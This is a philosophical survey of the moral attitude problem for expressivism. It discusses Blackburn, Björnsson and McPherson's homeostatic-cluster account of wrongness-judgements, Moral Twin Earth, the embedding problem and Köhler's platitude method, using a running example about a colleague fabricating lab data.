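Blackburn doubts there is a single moral emotion to define. In *Ruling Passions* he writes that an ethic may express itself in disdain instead of anger, or in "colourless administrative controls on conduct". He says a definition is hard to find because human emotions and motives take so many forms, and he doesn't think this makes morality mysterious. His view easily accommodates the shame society, and probably the society that prevents wrongs.

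But it also fits the musical snob, who disdains people who enjoy Wagner, and the librarian who fines someone for a late book. Blackburn therefore has to say which cases of disdain and control are moral. He suggests that various states count as moral because they developed out of a more unified basic attitude, or in reaction to it.

Björnsson and McPherson object that we can disagree with people on another planet even if they don't share this history. They develop the objection against Kauppinen's more detailed account, using the example of the society that weighs preferences. Blackburn's suggestion also seems to include too much. If our disdain for wrongdoers developed from a primitive anger at people who thwart us, the snob's disdain may have too. To exclude her, Blackburn would have to say which later developments of the attitude are moral, which requires the definition he had hoped to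 avoid.

### Blackburn and Sturgeon

In the 1991 exchange, Blackburn suggested instead that we count people with unusual attitudes as having ethical views because we need to engage with them in conversation, either to change their attitudes or to campaign against them. Sturgeon doubted that this could explain moral disagreement, because it is hard to see what two people disagree about if they share neither the content of a belief nor a type of attitude. Blackburn did little to develop the suggestion, but Björnsson and McPherson later built their functional account on it.

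Blackburn was also drawn to the idea that what finally matters is whether an act is the thing to do. This would make Merli's societies much easier to deal with, because people everywhere have to decide what to do, and their decisions can conflict whatever they feel. But Björnsson and McPherson's objection that this changes the subject still applies. Sturgeon made a related point in reply to Blackburn, that two societies can agree about what to do and still disagree about what is wrong.

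The idea would also weaken the expressivist's argument from Moral Twin Earth. If the visitor and the local disagree about whether to invent the data, that may be their whole disagreement. Their moral words could then refer to different properties, as Boyd's theory implies. Copp and Merli relied on this possibility when they defended realism against Horgan and Timmons.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) similarly separates the practical question from the question about meaning. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know which acts are right in our sense and which are right in the locals' sense. She would still have to decide which kind of knowledge to act on, and a theory of what the words mean would not decide this for her.

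### Whether a shared content would do better

Cognitivists can simply explain why Merli's procedure works. People in all these societies share the belief that inventing data is wrong. In one society the belief goes with guilt, in another with shame, and in a third with plans for prevention. If the content of this shared belief makes these judgements moral, expressivists were mistaken to look for a shared attitude.

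A cognitivist who gives this explanation needs to say what the shared content is. In *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, Björnsson explains sameness of content by asking whether two people who make the same judgement must succeed or fail together. If Arith and Metic both multiply 936 by 724 and get the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. But if Gus and Tibus both decide that there is something tasty in a vending machine, one may be right and the other wrong, because they like different things.

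Björnsson thinks there is little positive evidence that moral judges are like Arith and Metic. Two people may agree about all the effects of admitting refugees and still disagree about whether their country is obliged to admit them, because they have different ideas of what creates obligations. This is some evidence that they are trying to get different things right.

The procedure also works against definitions of the shared content. Suppose a cognitivist says that to think an act wrong is to believe that it breaks rules everyone could accept. Imagine a society that uses "wrong" as we do, but whose members mean that God forbids the act. It seems we could still disagree with them about whether lying is wrong. Björnsson and McPherson conclude that the moral attitude problem and the cognitivist's trouble with Moral Twin Earth are both instances of what they call the specification problem, the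 task of saying what separates real moral disagreement from merely apparent disagreement. Relativists who take moral judgements to be beliefs about how acts relate to our own attitudes face it too, because they have to say which attitudes they mean.

*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) defends cognitivism by proposing that there are moral kinds, as there are natural kinds such as water. People's beliefs about goodness do not settle which things belong to the kind, so people with wildly different moral views can still be talking about the same thing. Björnsson replies that things can be alike in many ways, and people may have different likenesses in mind. Boyd himself took seriously the possibility that "good" tracks different and incompatible ways for humans to flourish.

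Other cognitivists follow Moore in saying that no description in natural terms can capture the property of wrongness. Björnsson sees no reason to assume that people with very different moral views have the same non-natural property in mind. These cognitivists may seem safe from Merli's procedure only because few of them have offered an informative theory of what makes moral words refer to the property. Ayer's "special sort of moral disapproval" was similarly safe because he said too little about it for anyone to construct a counterexample. By contrast, Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, defend a naturalist theory that defines moral words in natural terms, and argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for it.

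A cognitivist can also question the intuitions. Jorn Sonderholm argued that people's intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, remarked that nobody had tried to test the argument's core assumption in nearly thirty years of debate. Björnsson cites studies in which people often denied that at least one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken. People may therefore see a real disagreement in these stories without thinking that the two sides hold contradictory beliefs about the same property. But doubts about the intuitions also help expressivists, because a cognitivist who gives no weight to intuitions about imaginary societies cannot use the shame society against Gibbard.

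## Moral disapproval as a cluster of features with a social function

Merli thought his procedure works because we still count a claim as moral when any one of its usual features is missing. Björnsson and McPherson point out that this suggests a theory on which an attitude counts as a wrongness-judgement if its overall score on the relevant features passes a vague threshold.

A theory that stopped there would be superficial, because it would not explain why these features count or what holds them together. Björnsson and McPherson credit this objection to the philosopher Nick Zangwill and answer it in two stages. First, they describe typical wrongness-judgements and argue that the features of these judgements help to sustain one another. Then they explain why people who make typical judgements would also be inclined to count many untypical ones as wrongness-judgements.

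### The five features

They call a wrongness-judgement paradigmatic if it has all of these features to a significant degree:

1. Aversion: other things being equal, the judge would rather the act did not happen, or wishes that it hadn't.
2. Personal-level acceptance: she accepts the judgement, which is more than having the act feel wrong to her. The man who winces at card games but sees nothing wrong with them lacks this feature.
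3. Engagement: she treats her grounds for the judgement as grounds for others to share it, and is disposed to argue with people who reject it.
4. Grounds: she believes or perceives that someone has intentionally harmed other people or things they care about, has risked such harm, or has crossed a boundary that is central to social cooperation.
5. Social hostility: she is disposed to turn against the person responsible, in ways that run from withholding kindness to ostracism and violence.

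Many non-moral judgements involve aversion, acceptance and engagement. A critic who thinks a dancer ruined a ballet may wish he had danced better, stand by her opinion and argue with people who enjoyed the performance. According to Björnsson and McPherson, the distinctive features of moral judgements are their grounds and their link to social hostility.

The grounds are broader than they may seem. Someone who believes that God punishes whole communities for one person's impurity will think a private act can put everyone's cooperation at risk. Someone else may think the impure act itself harms the community. The description also allows people to disagree about whose harm matters, for instance whether animals count in the same way as human beings. Alston's believer, who condemns an act solely because God forbids it, is a harder case, since he need not think the act harms anybody or threatens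 cooperation. His judgement is not paradigmatic, but it may still be a wrongness-judgement.

Social hostility can be mild. Wendy might stop doing Dana small favours, or decline to write a paper with her. She might also let Dana know that she will not work with her again unless Dana retracts the fabricated results. Björnsson and McPherson regard this as a kind of demand. They suggest that people tend to respond aggressively to physical harm but to shun those they consider disloyal or sexually deviant. Because the hostility is a disposition, Wendy has it even when she is too tired to show it.

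Some of the hostility is toward people who have done nothing wrong themselves but see nothing wrong in what others do. Most of us would be unhappy with a neighbour who thought there was nothing wrong with torturing babies, even if he would never hurt one. The theory includes the demand for agreement that Miller and Blackburn emphasised, but only as one part of one feature, and it allows that someone who doesn't make this demand, such as the tolerant vegetarian, can still make moral judgements.

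In Gibbard's theory, someone who makes a moral judgment thinks that anger at the wrongdoer is warranted. Björnsson and McPherson instead say that a paradigmatic judge is disposed to be angry, whether or not she has any opinion about her anger. They think this is truer to experience. Their theory then has to use acceptance for some of the purposes that warrant serves in Gibbard's, such as excluding Ira, who thinks his own fury silly.

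An expressivist who adopts the list has to check it for circularity. Acceptance means accepting a *judgement that something is wrong*, and engagement means engaging with other people's *moral* judgements, so both descriptions use the idea that the expressivist wants to explain. The self-referring definition that answered Miller's circularity objection to Blackburn's proposal can help here too. On this definition, the judge is in a state that includes standing by that very state and being ready to argue with people who are not in it. The expressivist can describe the rest of the state in terms of "harm", "cooperation" and "hostility", without mentioning wrongness, although people's moral views may sometimes influence what they call a harm.

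### How the features keep one another in place

Philosophers call a group of properties a homeostatic cluster when something tends to keep the properties together. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that diseases are an example. A disease's underlying malfunction explains why its symptoms, its response to treatment and its likely course tend to go together, but a patient can lack one of the usual symptoms and still have the disease.

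Björnsson and McPherson propose that paradigmatic wrongness-judgements form a cluster of this kind. In their account, each of the five features makes the others more likely, rather than all five having a single hidden cause. This is because human psychology has adapted to the needs of cooperation.

They begin with the connection between grounds and hostility. People who cooperate can lose what they have gained if others harm them or ignore the rules everyone relies on. Hostility discourages such behaviour because it can escalate to violence, so people generally try to avoid provoking it. A person whose hostility is aimed at threats to cooperation therefore helps to prevent them.

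Hostility is also risky for the person who shows it. If Wendy alone confronts Dana, she may make an enemy and achieve nothing. If the rest of the laboratory joins her, Dana has more to lose and each critic risks less. This gives people a reason to care how others respond to wrongdoers, which would explain why moral attitudes are intolerant.

Guilt helps in a different way, by showing others that a person has internalized the group's rules and already feels pressure to stop breaking them. Others can then safely relent. This protects her, which encourages her and others to learn to feel guilt.

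Aversion makes people more reliable partners, since someone who dislikes the acts she would punish is less likely to commit them. It also motivates people to prevent breaches of the cooperation they depend on. Acceptance and engagement are useful because the conditions for cooperation are complicated. For example, members of a laboratory have to work out, alone and together, what counts as cheating when they clean up messy data, and their attitudes have to change to match their conclusions.

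The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often reason about morality like lawyers defending a client. Björnsson and McPherson reply that this would not undermine their explanation, because talk of reasons can bring people's attitudes into agreement even if nobody reflects very rationally.

They offer a similar, briefer account of aesthetic judgements. These depend mainly on how things look or sound to people, and little of our cooperation depends on them, so they provide less support for hostility. It also makes sense that people distinguish less sharply between a painting seeming ugly and being ugly than between an act seeming wrong and being wrong. Judging Dana's fabrication requires beliefs about her motives and the effects on other people, and both kinds of belief can be mistaken.

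Much of this is conjecture. Björnsson and McPherson acknowledge that they argue largely from the armchair and that the theory needs serious empirical work. Showing that a package of features would be useful does not show that people have it because it is useful. Hostility can also destroy cooperation, as in a feud that continues after everyone has forgotten the original injury. The theory would need some evidence that moral hostility usually protects cooperation more than it damages it, at least in the conditions in which people acquired that hostility.

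### Scoring Dana's critics

Greg and Fay are hardest to tell apart from Wendy in their most demanding moods, when Greg despises colleagues who tolerate ugly graphs and Fay is angry with colleagues who are not worried about the laboratory's funding. The table shows their scores in those moods.

| Feature | Ira | Fay | Greg | Wendy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
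| Engagement | No | Only within the laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Grounds | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Social hostility | Hardly any | Only within the laboratory | Yes | Yes |

Fay's grounds are partly right because Dana is risking harm to somebody, Fay herself. But Fay would be just as frightened if an honest mistake threatened the funding. She is responding to the danger to her job, regardless of who caused it or why.

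Greg has four of the five features and lacks only the right grounds. Members of the society that merely prevents wrongs also have about four, since they have no essential disposition to hostility. Yet it seems natural to say that they make judgements about wrongness and that Greg does not when he objects to the graphs. The theory therefore cannot just count features and has to explain why Greg's missing feature matters more than theirs.

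### Why people count imperfect cases

When we say that someone thinks an act is wrong, we form expectations about how she will reason, feel and behave. In particular, we expect that it makes sense to argue with her. Björnsson and McPherson think that people use moral discussion to bring their attitudes closer together, and that this purpose has influenced whom we count as taking part. If we argued only with people whose attitudes already fitted the paradigm, we would miss the chance to influence everyone else. So we tend to treat people as making wrongness-judgements if their attitudes are roughly like ours. Björnsson and McPherson call this the functional demand for accommodation.

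According to the theory, the usefulness of discussion has affected how much weight people intuitively give to each feature, so they don't have to think about coordination when classifying a judgement. It also doesn't matter whether discussion would succeed in a particular case. Someone may be too stubborn to change his mind, or may be dead, but his judgement is still of a type that discussion tends to strengthen or modify.

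This explains why Greg's missing feature matters. When he complains about the graphs, he doesn't care whether the fabrication harmed anyone, so moral arguments do not affect his complaint. Philippa Foot described a similar but more extreme character, who claims that clasping one's hands three times a day is good in itself, whatever its consequences. We hesitate to call this a moral judgement. By contrast, the members of the preventive society respond to the same considerations as we do. We can argue with them about lying and broken promises, and they will act against what they come to condemn.

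Greg also makes genuine moral judgements about other things. In a footnote, Björnsson and McPherson suggest that if a person has two imperfect candidates for a wrongness-judgement, counting only the better one serves the purposes of discussion. We might still count the poorer candidate in someone who had nothing better. This gives expressivists a reply to the case of the musical snob, who is hostile to everyone who enjoys Wagner but insists that liking him is not immoral. She condemns lying and theft in the usual way, and her hatred of the music fits the paradigm much less well than that condemnation does. If a whole people had only attitudes like this hatred and used them to regulate their lives, it would be harder to say whether they had a morality.

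The other features also vary by degrees. People who condemn acts only for their consequences, or only for breaking duties, are close enough to the paradigm that hardly anyone doubts they are making moral judgements. We may be unsure about a group that objects to harm only when it affects a genetic or religious elite. Its members may have a horribly mistaken view about who matters morally, or they may care only about their elite and have no concept of wrongness.

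Two people can agree that an act is wrong but differ in how averse they are to it. But if somebody called an act *very* wrong and only faintly wished that it would not happen, we would doubt that he meant it. Similarly, a person who answers every moral question by saying that it depends on one's culture may not seem to have moral views of her own. Discussion is less useful for influencing her, since arguments about a culture's standards never affect her own attitudes.

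Acceptance can be missing too. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn accepts that helping a runaway slave is wrong, but he helps his friend Jim and cannot bring himself to give him up. Some readers say that Huck really understood, without admitting it to himself, that betraying Jim would be wrong. Others say only that it felt wrong to him. Björnsson and McPherson expect uncertainty in such cases, because Huck's feelings are suitable for coordination but would be difficult to engage through argument.

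### Hearts, cars and amoralists

The demand for accommodation does not explain why people sometimes attribute moral judgements to those who lack both aversion and hostility. Trying to influence an amoralist by moral discussion seems pointless if he does not care about anything that such a discussion could establish. Björnsson and McPherson explain these cases by comparing wrongness-judgements with hearts and cars. People classify hearts and cars mainly by what they are for, but they also count some that do not work. The comparison covers three ways of falling short:

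1. Something may be unfinished. A car on the assembly line has no steering wheel yet, and an embryo's heart is still forming. Children may likewise learn from their parents what is wrong before they acquire the usual preferences and feelings.
2. Something may be damaged or unable to operate where it is. A wreck is still a car, and so is an undamaged car with clamps on its wheels. In the same way, a person who once cared about right and wrong may stop because of listlessness, brain damage or disillusionment with morality. Milton's Satan has reversed his motives and now pursues evil.
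3. Something may be an imitation that is similar enough to the real thing, as an artificial heart is. A psychopath may intend to address the same question as other people and take himself to agree or disagree with them. Plato's Thrasymachus, who scorns justice, also belongs here. Björnsson and McPherson think that both artificial hearts and psychopaths' judgements are less clear cases than the others.

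The comparison also explains why people attribute moral judgements more readily to a lone amoralist than to a whole society of amoralists. The lone amoralist's judgement is like a broken or unfinished member of a familiar kind. But if nobody in the society has ever been moved by such judgements, there is nothing for them to be a broken or unfinished version of. Similarly, an object shaped like a wrecked car would not be a wrecked car if it were found on a planet where nobody had ever made a vehicle.

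Suppose the members of one society used to avoid and punish what they called "wrong" but have all become apathetic, while the members of another have never cared about what they call "wrong". This explanation also suggests that, even if the two societies now behave alike, it should seem easier to attribute moral judgements to the first. That seems right, though the difference may be slight.

Björnsson and McPherson objected to Kauppinen's theory partly because we can disagree with people whose judgements have a different history from ours. Their own theory also appeals to history, using a person's past to explain why a defective judgement still counts as a moral judgement, just as a wreck is still a car because of what it used to be. This is consistent with their objection, because they don't require every judgement that works properly to have come about in the same way.

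Bob, the furious bingo player, may be an imitation in their sense, since he means his moral words as other people do and has the hostility, but without any of the normal grounds for it. The theory does not settle whether he moralises, but it explains why reasonable people disagree about this.

### Gangs and football fans

Members of a gang may loathe informers, stand by that loathing, and drive out or even kill anyone who talks to the police. Informing harms other members and makes it harder for them to cooperate. The gang's attitude therefore seems to have most or all of the five features, including the two distinctive ones.

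Björnsson and McPherson call attitudes like this quasi-moral. They think similar mechanisms maintain such attitudes in gangs, families, and groups of professionals or sports fans. Quasi-moral attitudes differ from paradigmatic moral ones in which harms and forms of cooperation they concern, how far people engage with outsiders' opinions, and how intolerant they are. These differences are linked, because when an act threatens cooperation in general, outsiders may join in opposing it, which makes it worth discussing with them. A gang member, however, has little to gain from persuading a stranger that an informer deserved to be beaten.

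Many examples fit this description. A football fan furious with another fan for wearing a rival's scarf does not expect people who ignore football to share her anger. Fay's anger at her careless colleagues is similar. It helps keep a frightened group disciplined, and she has no reason to care what anybody outside the laboratory thinks of it.

However, some gang members despise informers everywhere, even in rival gangs, and would argue the point with anyone. Their attitude is not restricted in scope, and it seems fair to call it a moral view about loyalty, however mistaken. A harder case is a small, isolated people whose rules protect only their own members and who don't care what strangers believe. They resemble the ordinary gang in scope and engagement, but an anthropologist would naturally call their rules their morality. The suggestion about better and worse candidates may help again.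 A gang member who also thinks it wrong to cheat a stranger has an attitude that fits the paradigm better than his hatred of informers does, while the isolated people have nothing else that we could call a morality.

### Whether vagueness is a cost

Such a theory cannot draw a sharp line between moral disapproval and everything else. Björnsson and McPherson present this as an advantage, because people's opinions about which cases count as moral disapproval are not sharp either. They also allow that people may weigh the features differently. For example, someone who already believes that moral judgements describe facts might give more weight to what a judgement is about and less to the attitudes that accompany it.

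But a theory that can adjust its weights to suit every verdict explains very little. Björnsson himself, in his later chapter on disagreement, lists "capturing just the right amount of flexibility" as a potential problem for it. The theory makes predictions only if one can estimate how well people could coordinate through moral discussion without first deciding whether they are making moral judgements. One could, for example, describe the same imaginary societies to two groups of people, then ask one group how useful it would be to argue with the societies' members and the other whether those members think certain acts are wrong. If the two sets of answers did not vary together, that would count against the theory.

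A fanatic who believes he has a duty to kill unbelievers seems to be an awkward case for this account. No argument of ours would have any effect on him, and we have little prospect of coordinating with him or his movement, but nobody doubts that he is making a moral judgement. Björnsson and McPherson could reply that his judgement has all five features and that judgements with those features are usually open to discussion. But then whether a judgement counts as moral depends directly on how closely it resembles the paradigm. The usefulness of discussion would explain, at most, why people came to care about the resemblance.

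This vagueness does not prevent the theory from distinguishing Wendy from her colleagues. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. The moral attitude problem requires expressivists to tell clear cases of moral disapproval from clear cases of dislike. An answer that made Bob or the isolated people clear cases too would be suspicious.

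### Whether the theory is still non-cognitivist

According to ordinary expressivism, everyone who thinks an act wrong has the same type of attitude towards it. Björnsson and McPherson drop this claim and allow a judgement to count as a wrongness-judgement because of its grounds and its responsiveness to moral argument, even if it involves no distinctive attitude. The listless person who still says that stealing is wrong may just have a belief about stealing.

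They still call their view "clearly non-cognitivist in spirit". Wrongness-judgements belong together because they are related to a paradigm whose features have a practical function, not because they share a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of non-cognitivism allows this, since on that definition people who utter moral sentences are not *typically* expressing beliefs. If the theory is correct, expressivists can still say what Wendy has and Greg lacks, but they can no longer say that to judge an act wrong simply is to disapprove of it.

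This concession makes the logic of moral language harder for an expressivist to explain. If some wrongness-judgements are attitudes and others are beliefs, her explanation of moral reasoning will cover only the attitudes. Björnsson and McPherson separate this problem, which concerns how one person's judgements fit together, from the question of when another person's judgement can be translated into one's own, and they claim to answer only the question about translation. They say that an expressivist could add an ordinary cognitivist explanation for the beliefs, or use a hybrid theory that covers both attitudes and beliefs. Either option would be more complicated than the view that Ayer and Stevenson defended.

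Sturgeon's objection to Blackburn also applies, because Wendy and a member of the shame society may share neither a belief nor a type of attitude. Expressivists usually appeal to Stevenson's "disagreement in attitude", but Björnsson gives examples to show that people can have conflicting attitudes without disagreeing, and can disagree without having conflicting attitudes. Two people may each want to be chosen as the buyer of an apartment, without objecting if the seller chooses the other. Their wishes conflict, but they don't seem to disagree about anything. In another example, one person thinks it would be morally better for a man to do something, and prefers that he do it. A second thinks it makes no moral difference whether he does it, and is indifferent. They clearly disagree, even though the second person has nothing against what the first prefers.

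Björnsson proposes instead that people disagree if they are in states they would characteristically express by contradicting each other. On his account, one utterance contradicts another if fully accepting one involves rejecting the other. Wanting the same apartment does not by itself give the two buyers anything contradictory to say. The other two people do have contradictory things to say, because nobody can fully accept both that an option is better and that it is equally good. Wendy and the member of the shame society disagree in this sense if his word translates as "wrong" and he denies that it applies to Dana's fabrication.

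The proposal then depends entirely on the translation, so it needs a solution to the specification problem and cannot provide one. Björnsson also worries that the proposal may get the explanation backwards, since it seems more natural to say that people contradict each other because they disagree. He regards the question as open.

Other expressivists have since given morality's function a larger part in their theories. In *Practical expressivism*, Sinclair calls morality a "coordination device" that people use to sustain and refine mutually beneficial patterns of behaviour. Köhler (2022), in a review of the book also titled *Practical Expressivism*, describes the idea that moral practice serves coordination as a core but underappreciated part of expressivism. In the chapter *Practical Expressivism, Expression, and Quasi-Realism*, Sinclair writes that people who make moral judgements claim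 objective authority for their attitudes, which involves being prepared to defend them and to insist that others accept them. This corresponds to engagement and intolerance in Björnsson and McPherson's theory. Greg has both, so someone who wants to exclude him needs to appeal to further features, such as the grounds of the attitude or its part in coordinating behaviour.

### Whether cognitivists could adopt it

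Relativists think that the facts a moral judgement describes can vary from one judge to another. They could use much of the theory, and Björnsson and McPherson mention several ways. A relativist could say that a wrongness-judgement is true if the act breaks the norms on which the judge's society is trying to coordinate. Or he could say that the judge's own attitudes, as the five features describe them, determine what her word "wrong" refers to. He could even allow that moral sentences have no definite factual content, but hold that a person who judges an act is still trying to find out whether it meets some standard she endorses.

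Björnsson and McPherson think the theory is much less useful to cognitivists who reject relativism. These cognitivists hold that everyone who judges an act wrong attributes the same property to it. If so, it seems that when we attribute such judgements, we are fundamentally trying to keep track of what people believe. But then it is unclear why we would ignore differences in content as readily as we seem to when we think about Moral Twin Earth. Björnsson and McPherson conclude that the specification problem supports non-cognitivism, although it looked like an objection to it.

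This conclusion is too strong. If people treat one another as disagreeing because it is useful, they would probably do it whether or not their words referred to the same property. A cognitivist can therefore accept the whole explanation of our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth and use it to argue that those intuitions are no evidence of what "wrong" refers to. Björnsson reports that a common reply to Horgan and Timmons already takes this form. The cognitivist agrees that the practical role of moral words explains the disagreement, but denies that this role is part of the words' content. Björnsson and McPherson have given expressivists a way to answer Merli, but they have not shown that cognitivists lack one.

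Views other than expressivism can also use the idea of a homeostatic cluster. Kumar uses it to argue that moral judgement is a hybrid of moral belief and moral emotion. On his view, conscious deliberation produces the beliefs and unconscious intuition produces the emotions, but moral judgement is a single kind of thing because the two processes are integrated. His cluster could explain many of the same cases, including people whose moral beliefs no longer come with the usual emotions. But he has to say what makes a belief a *moral* belief, and a cognitivist who answers that it is about wrongness is repeating Hooker's easy answer.

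Gert (2018), in *Neo-pragmatism, morality, and the specification problem*, rejects the search for either a special attitude or a special content. He agrees that the specification problem affects both expressivists and cognitivists, and argues that neo-pragmatism avoids the problems of their existing solutions. Neo-pragmatists explain words by how people use them, without starting from something the words express or refer to. This makes it less surprising that speakers of a moral language can differ so much in what they feel and believe. The neo-pragmatist must still say which uses of a word make it a moral one, and the five features are an obvious place to begin.

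## The part moral disapproval plays in reasoning and inquiry

Acceptance and engagement, two of the five features Björnsson and McPherson list, concern how a person reasons about her judgement rather than how she feels about the act. An expressivist could try to solve the moral attitude problem using only features like these. She would say that Wendy's disapproval of Dana's fabrication is a moral judgement, and Ira's irritation mere dislike, because Wendy's attitude plays a part in her reasoning that Ira's does not play in his.

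Suppose Wendy wondered whether it is wrong to leave an odd measurement out of a graph. She thought about what readers would assume, asked a colleague, and decided it was wrong. Later she learned how often instruments misfire and concluded that she had been mistaken. Someone who dislikes olives, by contrast, is entitled to her dislike without investigating whether she has it or having a reason for it. If she starts to like olives, she has changed, but she need not think she was ever wrong about them.

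Wendy can also draw conclusions from her judgement. She reasons that if fabricating data is wrong, then so is helping someone do it, so she refuses to help Dana. Ira's irritation does not by itself give him a premise. He can reason from the fact that Dana irritates him and decide to move his desk, but his premise is then a belief about himself.

The proposal is awkward for expressivists, because people typically wonder, give reasons and draw conclusions with beliefs. Köhler (2014), in *Beyond Frege-Geach*, takes up Michael Smith's observation that moral judgements seem to work partly like beliefs and partly like desires. They enter into inferences, but they also move people to act and are closely connected with emotions. Expressivists usually accept Hume's view that no single state can play both roles, so they have to explain how an attitude that is fundamentally like a desire can look so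 much like a belief.

### The embedding problem

Inference causes expressivists the most famous difficulty. The British philosopher Peter Geach raised it in 1960, and philosophers call it the embedding problem or the Frege-Geach problem. Wendy's reasoning about Dana has this form:

1. If fabricating data is wrong, then helping Dana to fabricate data is wrong.
2. Fabricating data is wrong.
3. Therefore, helping Dana to fabricate data is wrong.

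The argument is valid only if "fabricating data is wrong" means the same in both premises. According to expressivists, the words in the second premise get their meaning from the disapproval they express. But a person who asserts only the first premise need not disapprove of anything. If the words mean something different there, the argument is invalid, like one that uses "bank" for a riverside in one premise and for a business in the next.

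Many expressivists now use a standard method from linguistics to handle the logic. Brown (2025) explains in *Moral inferentialism and moral psychology* that linguists already evaluate sentences relative to a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be, and that expressivists can add a second item, such as a set of standards. "Fabricating data is wrong" then holds relative to a world and a set of standards if those standards forbid fabricating data in that world. The first premise rules out every combination of world and standards on which fabrication is forbidden but helping is allowed, and the second rules out every combination on which fabrication is allowed. Anyone who accepts both premises therefore cannot consistently leave open a combination on which helping is allowed.

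Expressivists who take this approach still have to say what state of mind a person is in when she rules out a set of standards. They cannot get this from the logic, which would work equally well for standards of elegance. For example, Greg can reason that if Dana's graphs are ugly, the poster that reproduces them is ugly too.

### Köhler's list of platitudes

Köhler gives a fuller account of the attitude in a chapter that draws heavily on his 2013 article "Do Expressivists Have an Attitude Problem?". He extends the moral attitude problem to all normative judgements, meaning judgements whose main function is to settle what to do, feel or believe. Expressivists seem to have two unattractive options. They can say that normative judgement is an attitude of its own kind, but this tells us little and makes it hard to see how the attitude fits into a scientific picture of the mind. Or they can identify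 it with familiar attitudes such as desires and plans, but then Miller will ask whether someone with those attitudes is really moralizing.

Cognitivists face the same choice about moral facts, as Köhler points out, so expressivists can borrow their replies. He works out one of them in detail, the idea that a definition can be a conceptual truth without being obvious. He uses a method that David Lewis and Frank Jackson developed for other concepts:

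1. Collect the platitudes about judging an act wrong, meaning the claims that people implicitly rely on when they decide who is making such a judgement.
2. Remove any errors and inconsistencies, and organise what remains into a theory.
3. Rewrite the theory so that each kind of normative judgement appears in it only as a name, such as "the state of making a moral wrongness judgement".
4. Replace each name with a variable, and claim that exactly one set of states fits the resulting description.
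5. Find out which states in fact fit it.

Köhler's candidate platitudes include the claim that someone who judges an act wrong is disposed, other things being equal, to avoid it, to be angry with people who do it and to feel guilty if she does it herself. Others concern logic, such as the claim that judging an act wrong is inconsistent with judging that it is not wrong. He starts with simple judgements because logically complex ones are harder to classify. "Two and two make four or murder is wrong" contains a moral judgement, but it hardly seems to be a normative judgement itself.

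If *T* is everything the theory claims about a single state, the fourth step gives a formula like this:

∃x{T[x] ∧ ∀y(T[y] ↔ y = x)}

In words, exactly one state does everything the theory describes. The description no longer mentions wrongness, so it is not circular. The self-referring definition that answered Miller's charge of circularity was a small example of the same device.

The method may also help Gibbard with the objection that guilt already contains the thought that one has done wrong. An expressivist could replace that thought with a variable wherever it occurs, including inside guilt, and then identify the thought and the feeling together by their connections with avoidance, anger and making amends. This would work only if exactly one pair of states has those connections.

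Köhler compares the platitudes to grammar rules, which people follow without being able to state, so competent speakers may not recognise a correct definition. Still, his method handles the example of the musical snob mainly because it produces a richer definition than Blackburn's, not because it excuses expressivists from explaining her. She demands that everyone share her hatred of Wagner, but she would feel embarrassed rather than guilty if she caught herself enjoying *Parsifal*.

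Expressivists and cognitivists diverge at the last step. Köhler deliberately words the platitudes so that both sides can accept them, so the finished description does not show that the state is non-cognitive. Expressivists would have to argue separately that only a desire-like state could fit it. They would not have to find a familiar attitude that fits, because a description this detailed is informative even if the attitude belongs to a kind of its own. But Köhler only sketches the argument they need, and describes it as a major research programme.

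He also considers Merli's societies, in which people use "wrong" as we do but have a different attitude. He replies that the state that does the job in us might differ from the state that does it in them. Philosophers who identify pain with a brain state often say something similar about creatures with different brains. This is a good reply if the other society's attitude does the same job. But members of the shame society feel shame where the platitudes mention guilt, so their attitude has a different role. An expressivist could require a state to fit only most of the platitudes, but then she would be defending something close to the cluster theory.

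### Inquiry about taste and prudence

The platitudes about guilt and anger exclude Greg and Fay, but those about inference don't, and neither does anything else in the proposal about inquiry. For example, Greg can wonder whether Dana's graphs are really ugly or just unfamiliar. He can look at them again, point to the crowded labels, and later admit that he judged one of the graphs unfairly.

Fay asks whether the fraud threatens her job, and she can turn out to be mistaken more clearly than Wendy can. If she learns that the funders have already renewed the grant, she will conclude that she was wrong to think the fraud was bad for her. Anyone else who considers Fay's interests can agree, so her conclusion doesn't hold only for her. Some questions about what people ought to think have nothing to do with morality, such as whether a scientist ought to believe a surprising result.

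The contrast with olives is therefore misleading, because it compares disliking something with judging it. Nobody has to inquire whether she dislikes olives or feels uneasy about lying, but a cook can inquire whether olives would be good in a stew. People make judgements about food and graphs as well as about fraud.

People distinguish more sharply between seeming and being wrong than between seeming and being ugly, so a defender might answer that moral inquiry is more demanding. But this difference is only one of degree, and there is no such difference between morality and prudence. A person may also make moral judgements without being willing to inquire into them. A woman raised to think blasphemy wrong may believe it is sinful even to question this. She draws conclusions from her judgement, such as which books to keep in the house, but never treats it as an open question. If the proposal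 required willingness to inquire, it would wrongly exclude judgements like hers, as well as failing to exclude some non-moral ones.

*Expressivism, but at a Whole Other Level* (Köhler 2023) distinguishes kinds of normative judgement by what they regulate. Judgements about evidence regulate beliefs, whereas moral judgements regulate intentions and reactive attitudes. When Wendy concludes that Dana acted wrongly, she becomes more inclined to resent Dana and less willing to work with her, and her resentment should fade if a good excuse comes to light. Greg's verdict on the graphs does not regulate his resentment in this way. This answer separates Wendy's judgement from Greg's by its link to blame, so an expressivist who adopts it must also account for people who think acts wrong but reject blame altogether.

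### Beliefs that do not describe

Köhler has also changed his mind about normative judgements. In his thesis he defended the view that they are desire-like attitudes that people can properly call beliefs. He now thinks they are simply beliefs and need not be desire-like at all. He argues that expressivists can say this if they distinguish normative from descriptive beliefs by explaining differently how each gets its content.

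Köhler starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. The belief that there is beer in the fridge typically arises when someone sees beer there, and together with a desire for beer it leads her to go to the kitchen. An explanation of why her belief is about beer has to mention that it tracks beer. According to Köhler, a normative belief has its content because of how it organises and controls other states, and an explanation of that content does not have to mention anything the belief tracks. He calls this view conceptual role expressivism.

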